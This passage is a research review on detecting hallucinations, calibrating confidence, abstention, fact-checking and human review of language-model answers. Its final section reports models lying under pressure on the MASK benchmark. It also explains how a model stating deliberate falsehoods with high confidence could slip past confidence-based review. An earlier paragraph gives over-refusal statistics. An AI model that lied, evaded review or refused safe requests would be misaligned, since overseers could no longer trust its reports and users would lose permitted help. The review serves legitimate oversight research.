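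z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) ds.

A second variant lets each new token influence the state, and a third adds random noise. A final classifier turns the states into a probability that the statement is false. Training needs labelled statements and takes about twice as long as for SAPLMA. The method works only on models whose activations are accessible.

For the hardest test, Geng's team took short statements about companies, scientific facts, cities and inventions, and had GPT-4o write opposites that differed by only a few words. On the company statements with Llama-2-7B, the noisy variant of the team's method did best, with an AUROC of 0.738, against 0.514 for P(True) and 0.540 for SAPLMA. SAPLMA, an older probe, was a weak baseline here, since a plain average of token probabilities scored 0.590. The best variant depended on the model. With Vicuna-13B, the steered variant scored 0.798 and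 the noisy one 0.723. Choosing the best variant after the test slightly overstates the lead a user could expect.

HD-NDEs had a much smaller advantage on four question-answering sets, where the leading probes came within six points. For these sets, the researchers deliberately picked true and false answers with very different wording, which made the last token more informative. The method therefore seems to help most where a small change early in a sentence makes it false.

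Both tests used supplied statements and answers, so they don't measure how well HD-NDEs finds a model's own errors. A detector's results can differ greatly between the two settings. INSIDE, which measures the spread of activations across sampled answers, had an AUROC of about 0.80 on TruthfulQA in the HD-NDEs tests. Xia and colleagues found it close to guessing on TruthfulQA when they used a newer Llama model's own answers to multiple-choice questions. The models in the HD-NDEs tests, which also include Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, are all old and small by current standards.

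Trained detectors may also learn features of their training data that have little to do with truth. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) warns that these detectors may fail on new subjects or on kinds of hallucination absent from training. When Geng's team trained detectors on sentences about companies, facts and cities and tested them on sentences about inventions, the HD-NDEs variants lost less than two points and SAPLMA lost about four. But Probe@Exact, another older probe, lost only 0.8 points, so HD-NDEs was not the only method that handled the new subject well. The change of subject was also mild, since all four subjects used the same kind of edited sentence.

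Tan and colleagues ran a somewhat harder test by training the probe on one question set and testing it on another. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.91 on varying errors and from 0.79 to 0.73 on repeated errors, where a probe is most needed.

### Questions with more than one answer

Agreement can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a model may give different answers when several are correct. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain this by writing p* for the true distribution of answers and p for the model's. The total uncertainty is

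CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

CE is the cross-entropy between the distribution of true answers and the model's distribution. H(p*) is the entropy of the true answers, which measures ambiguity, and KL is the mismatch between the model and the truth. With only one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the mismatch is −ln p(right answer). In that case, high entropy in the model's answers guarantees a large mismatch, because when the answers are widely spread, none of them can have much probability, including the right one.

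The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several correct answers. A model asked for one component of the fire triangle can correctly answer heat, fuel or oxygen. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true shares from how often the facts occur together in text, and got 35%, 36% and 29%. A model that reproduces these shares has no mismatch, but its entropy is 1.1 nats, higher than in the example above with three competing answers.

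A better formula for spread cannot solve this problem. For any model distribution p, the true distribution might equal p, or it might put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p. With K possible answers, the mismatch is zero in the first case and at least ln K in the second, but a method that uses only p gives both cases the same score. Tomov and colleagues found that existing methods performed close to chance on two sets of ambiguous questions.

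Their target is stricter than finding false answers. A model that always answers "oxygen" is never wrong about the fire triangle, but it has a large mismatch. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers directly and found a smaller loss. Preslav Nakov, who co-wrote the survey with Geng, also worked on this study.

The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 methods on five models and scored each method by prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves as a system discards its least confident answers. Discarding answers at random scores 0, and discarding every wrong answer before any right one scores 1. The table gives averages over the five models.

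| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

The two kinds of difficult question caused opposite errors. When a question had several right answers, the model divided its probability among them, and the methods wrongly treated this variety as a sign that the model didn't know the answer. When a question left out a detail, models almost never asked for it. They settled on one interpretation and often kept to it, so confidence was too high.

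These results are relevant to human disagreement, one of the survey's open problems. If a model's answers to "Is this comment offensive?" split six to four, semantic entropy is 0.67 nats whether the model doesn't understand the comment or has accurately reproduced a split among people.

A detector can do better if it also estimates whether the question is ambiguous. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then weighted their outputs by the estimated chance of ambiguity. On a set of ambiguous questions with Qwen3-14B, this raised the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513. A detector that already combined six signals gained much less, from 0.555 to 0.571.

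The method needs training questions with ambiguity labels. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from recognising ambiguity, because giving the system the true labels raised the ratio only to 0.471. The extra network may be detecting something else that helps predict errors.

### Grading, length and reasoning

Every score in these tests depends on which answers the grader counts as correct. Staliūnaitė and colleagues graded the same Qwen3-14B answers in two ways. A language model acting as judge accepted 52.6% of them, and a stricter program that checks factual agreement gave an average score of 0.332. For example, only the judge accepted "2001" where the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year". Xia and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to grade its own answers, so a weakness in the model could affect both the answers and the grades.

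Answer length can also distort a detector's score. If a grader tends to reject long answers, a detector that gives long answers low confidence will score well even if it can't identify false ones. Goloburda and colleagues found similar answer lengths across their three types of question, so length probably does not explain the differences between types. This doesn't rule out a length effect among right and wrong answers to the same type of question.

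Most of this evidence also concerns short answers. A developer can split a long answer into claims and score each one, but Xia and colleagues point out that this ignores the connections between sentences. Reasoning models add another difficulty because an early mistake can carry through to the conclusion, and different lines of reasoning can diverge. Goloburda and colleagues left such models out, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so their figures may be a poor guide to detection in models that reason at length before answering.

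## Studies of selective answering, fact-checking and human review

A system with a confidence score for each answer can withhold doubtful answers, check them against outside evidence, or pass them to a person. Each option requires a confidence threshold, and the right threshold depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

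p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and otherwise abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, and points out that the rule gives a model an incentive but no estimate of its true chance of success.

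The table applies this rule to the earlier 100-answer example and gives the total score for three policies. In that example, 48 of the 60 answers at 95% confidence were right, as were 28 of the 40 at 70%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer all 100 | Answer only the 60 at 95% | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 (threshold 75%) | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 (threshold 90%) | −140 | −60 | 0 |

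With a penalty of 3, selective answering is the best policy. With a penalty of 9, the model should not answer at all, because even its most confident answers are right only 80% of the time. But the model is overconfident and states 95% confidence in those answers, which passes the 90% threshold, so it loses 60 points by following the rule.

The top row illustrates an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). When a test has no penalty for errors, guessing can raise a score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, which favours guessing at every stage.

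Kalai's team also argue that hallucination begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Their proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false output is then at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. No classifier can do well on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This prediction is for the model before any later training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

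### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

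The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy grading, because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones, but it raised every score under grading with stated penalties. These results support the argument about incentives, though they do not show how much of today's hallucination comes from grading.

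Small open models respond even less to a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points instead of raising it. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model compares its confidence with the threshold. The models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct, so a lack of self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

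Confidence has some influence on whether models abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested for this link by measuring models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then letting them abstain on the same questions. But models often don't apply the threshold they are told to use. Moon cites a result in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

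A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, for example to P(True) scores. Raising the threshold then never produces more answers. This method worked well at a 50% threshold when Moon adjusted the scores using labelled answers to the test questions. When Moon adjusted the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied the adjustment to another, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than offering the model "I abstain" as an answer.

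A model can also achieve a low error rate by declining to answer too often. *I-CALM* (2026) therefore asks for a best guess after each abstention, to see what the model withheld. In the 100-answer example, abstaining on the 40 less confident answers avoids 12 errors but also withholds 28 correct answers, so users see only 63% of the model's correct answers.

### Unanswerable questions and current models

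Some questions can't be answered without more information. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, for example, the owner can't work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 such datasets in *AbstentionBench*, with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, including questions with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. Model size made almost no difference to abstention across the Llama models they compared.

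Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models, built on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained correctly 24% less on average than the originals. When a question lacked a necessary detail, they often invented it and solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them reason longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

This seems to conflict with LifeEval, which found that reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than other models. But LifeEval asked for a percentage, while AbstentionBench tests whether a model states, without being asked, that it can't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that such models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to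 say so. At least part of the failure is therefore in reporting uncertainty. The two reasoning models were also adapted from open models that are now old, so the 24% may not apply to current systems.

The choice of reward probably affects abstention more than reasoning itself does. In Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published each training stage, abstention mostly improved during the early stages and fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This drop follows from Kalai's argument if abstaining earns no reward. Other rewards have improved abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain the problem, and its refusals also improved on two benchmarks absent from training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an improvement on tasks that lack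 necessary information.

Current models vary widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and its published scores imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. If each wrong answer took away 3 points instead of 1, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable about 2, so Gemini is much safer to rely on where errors do serious harm, even though Fable knows more of the facts.

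Scores have risen substantially in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. This lowers most scores, so the improvement is not the result of an easier test.

Geng's work on "safety calibration" concerns refusing dangerous requests rather than abstaining out of doubt. *VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of safe requests that a model answers without needless warnings and the share of unsafe requests that it refuses or flags. Neither measure uses a confidence score. On pairs of similar-looking images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 89.1% of unsafe requests correctly but only 67.7% of safe ones, while DeepSeek-VL handled 26.9% of unsafe requests correctly and 96.2% of safe ones.

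### Fact-checking

A system can use a model's low confidence to choose which claims to check. Suppose a model drafts the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930" and gives the year a low probability. The system turns the doubtful part into a question, searches for the answer, finds 1932 and corrects the sentence before the model continues, since later sentences may build on the mistake. A system can also retrieve documents and have the model rewrite the sentence from them. If the model gave 1930 a high probability, the system would neither check nor rewrite the sentence.

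The alternative is to check every claim, however confident the model is. *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Geng co-wrote, provides software that splits a document into claims, retrieves evidence for each one and judges whether the claim is true or false. Users can combine steps from different fact-checking systems. A second module tests how factual a language model is, and a third tests automatic fact-checkers against human labels, because they can also be wrong. Checking everything can catch confident errors, but it requires a search for every claim.

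Geng also studied whether a model could judge claims from memory alone. In *Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Real-World Fact-Checking*, Geng, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) gave models a claim and an image and asked for a verdict, an explanation and a confidence percentage. The study addressed the survey's question of whether models that accept images are calibrated. One of its four datasets, Post-4V, contained only fact-checks published after the release of GPT-4V, which reduced the risk that the model had seen the answers in training.

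| Dataset | Claims | GPT-4V accuracy | LLaVA-13b accuracy | Always giving the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fauxtography | 400 | 82.1% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| COSMOS | 480 | 80.0% | 67.7% | 50.0% |
| MOCHEG | 504 | 83.5% | 58.1% | 53.0% |
| Post-4V | 186 | 73.7% | 55.9% | 56.5% |

GPT-4V was close to calibrated and the open model LLaVA-13b was overconfident, which matches the pattern the survey describes. Both models are now obsolete, but one side experiment is still useful. When GPT-4V had to reason before giving its verdict, the number of Fauxtography claims on which it expressed uncertainty rose from 29 to 72. Its accuracy on the claims it did judge barely changed, from 81.9% to 80.7%, but its overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 63.8%, mainly because uncertain answers don't count as correct in that measure. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have rejected the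 more cautious setting.

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 6,000 claims and let them answer "Unknown". Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed claims against false alarms) of 73.5, and answered "Unknown" on 7.6% of claims. DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.1 and answered "Unknown" on 18.6%. Yang's team warn against both excessive caution and excessive confidence, but their results table marks a lower "Unknown" rate as better, which creates the same incentive that Kalai criticises. Newer models still need to be used with care, as two GPT-6 models were overconfident when judging hallucinations.

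### Sending doubtful answers to a person

In the 100-answer example, a person who reviews the 40 least confident answers finds 12 of the 24 errors. The other 12 remain among the 60 unreviewed answers. If they reviewed 40 answers at random, they would find 9.6 errors on average, so using this model's confidence to choose answers helps only slightly.

Overconfidence also leads to poor choices about which answers to review. Suppose a check costs $10, always finds any error, and prevents a loss of $100. Checking then saves money on average whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. The model's 95% confidence implies a 5% chance of error, so the system skips those 60 answers. Their actual error rate is 20%, so checking all of them would have saved money.

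In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had participants read a model's explanation and judge how likely its answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their trust even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's own confidence, participants estimated its accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

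The wording of the doubt matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed people medical questions with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants were less likely to agree with it and more accurate overall. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect. In both studies, a well-calibrated score would not have helped readers unless the system put its doubt into words.

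In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), the robot-planning paper cited in the survey's first version, Allen Ren and colleagues had a language model propose several next actions and give each a probability. The robot keeps every action whose probability is above a cutoff. It acts if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several. For example, if it is told to put a bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which bowl.

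The researchers set the cutoff using example tasks with known answers, so that the right action stays on the list at a chosen rate, such as 85% of the time. This guarantee does not require calibrated probabilities, because poor calibration only makes the lists longer and the robot ask for help more often. However, new tasks must resemble the examples, so the guarantee may fail without any sign when the robot moves to an unfamiliar kitchen.

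Few published studies have observed deployed systems that send low-confidence answers to people for review. Experiments could overstate the benefit of review at work, because participants in a short study may read more carefully than an employee who reviews hundreds of answers a day.

### Honesty and oversight

Honest reporting means stating the estimate the model actually has, even if that estimate is poorly calibrated. A model that estimates 90%, reports 90% and is right 60% of the time is overconfident but honest, whereas a model that estimates 60% and reports 90% is misreporting. A model can also deceive people without misreporting, by making only true statements and leaving out an important one.

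Richard Ren and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to test honesty separately from accuracy. They first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then give it a reason to say something else. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the stated belief, so sincere mistakes are excluded. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not reliably more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure. The method assumes that models answer the neutral questions sincerely, which would be false for a model that consistently misreported its beliefs.

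Anthropic's constitution covers how its Claude models report confidence, and says they should convey neither more nor less than they have. OpenAI's rule covers when to answer, ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague. It doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another, so it is consistent with any confidence threshold between 0 and 100%, and a model can't use it to decide whether to answer at 60% confidence.

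Confidence scores help an overseer most with honest mistakes. A model that lacks a fact often shows some sign of doubt, and a low score can send the answer to a reviewer. But a model that gives a deliberately false answer can avoid review by stating a confidence above the review threshold, such as 95%. A calibration test might not reveal this. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, replacing ten of the right answers with deliberate falsehoods lowers its accuracy only to 89%.

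A model's internal signals are harder to fake than the confidence percentage it states, but researchers have mostly tested them on ordinary errors. A model may not be uncertain when it states a deliberate falsehood, and if it repeated the falsehood in every sample, semantic entropy would not detect it.

Random checks do not depend on the model's cooperation. In the 100-answer example, a reviewer who checked ten of the 60 high-confidence answers at random would find at least one of the 12 errors about 91% of the time. Finding rare falsehoods requires far larger samples. If a model lied in one of every 100 answers, a random check of ten answers would find none of the lies about 90% of the time.
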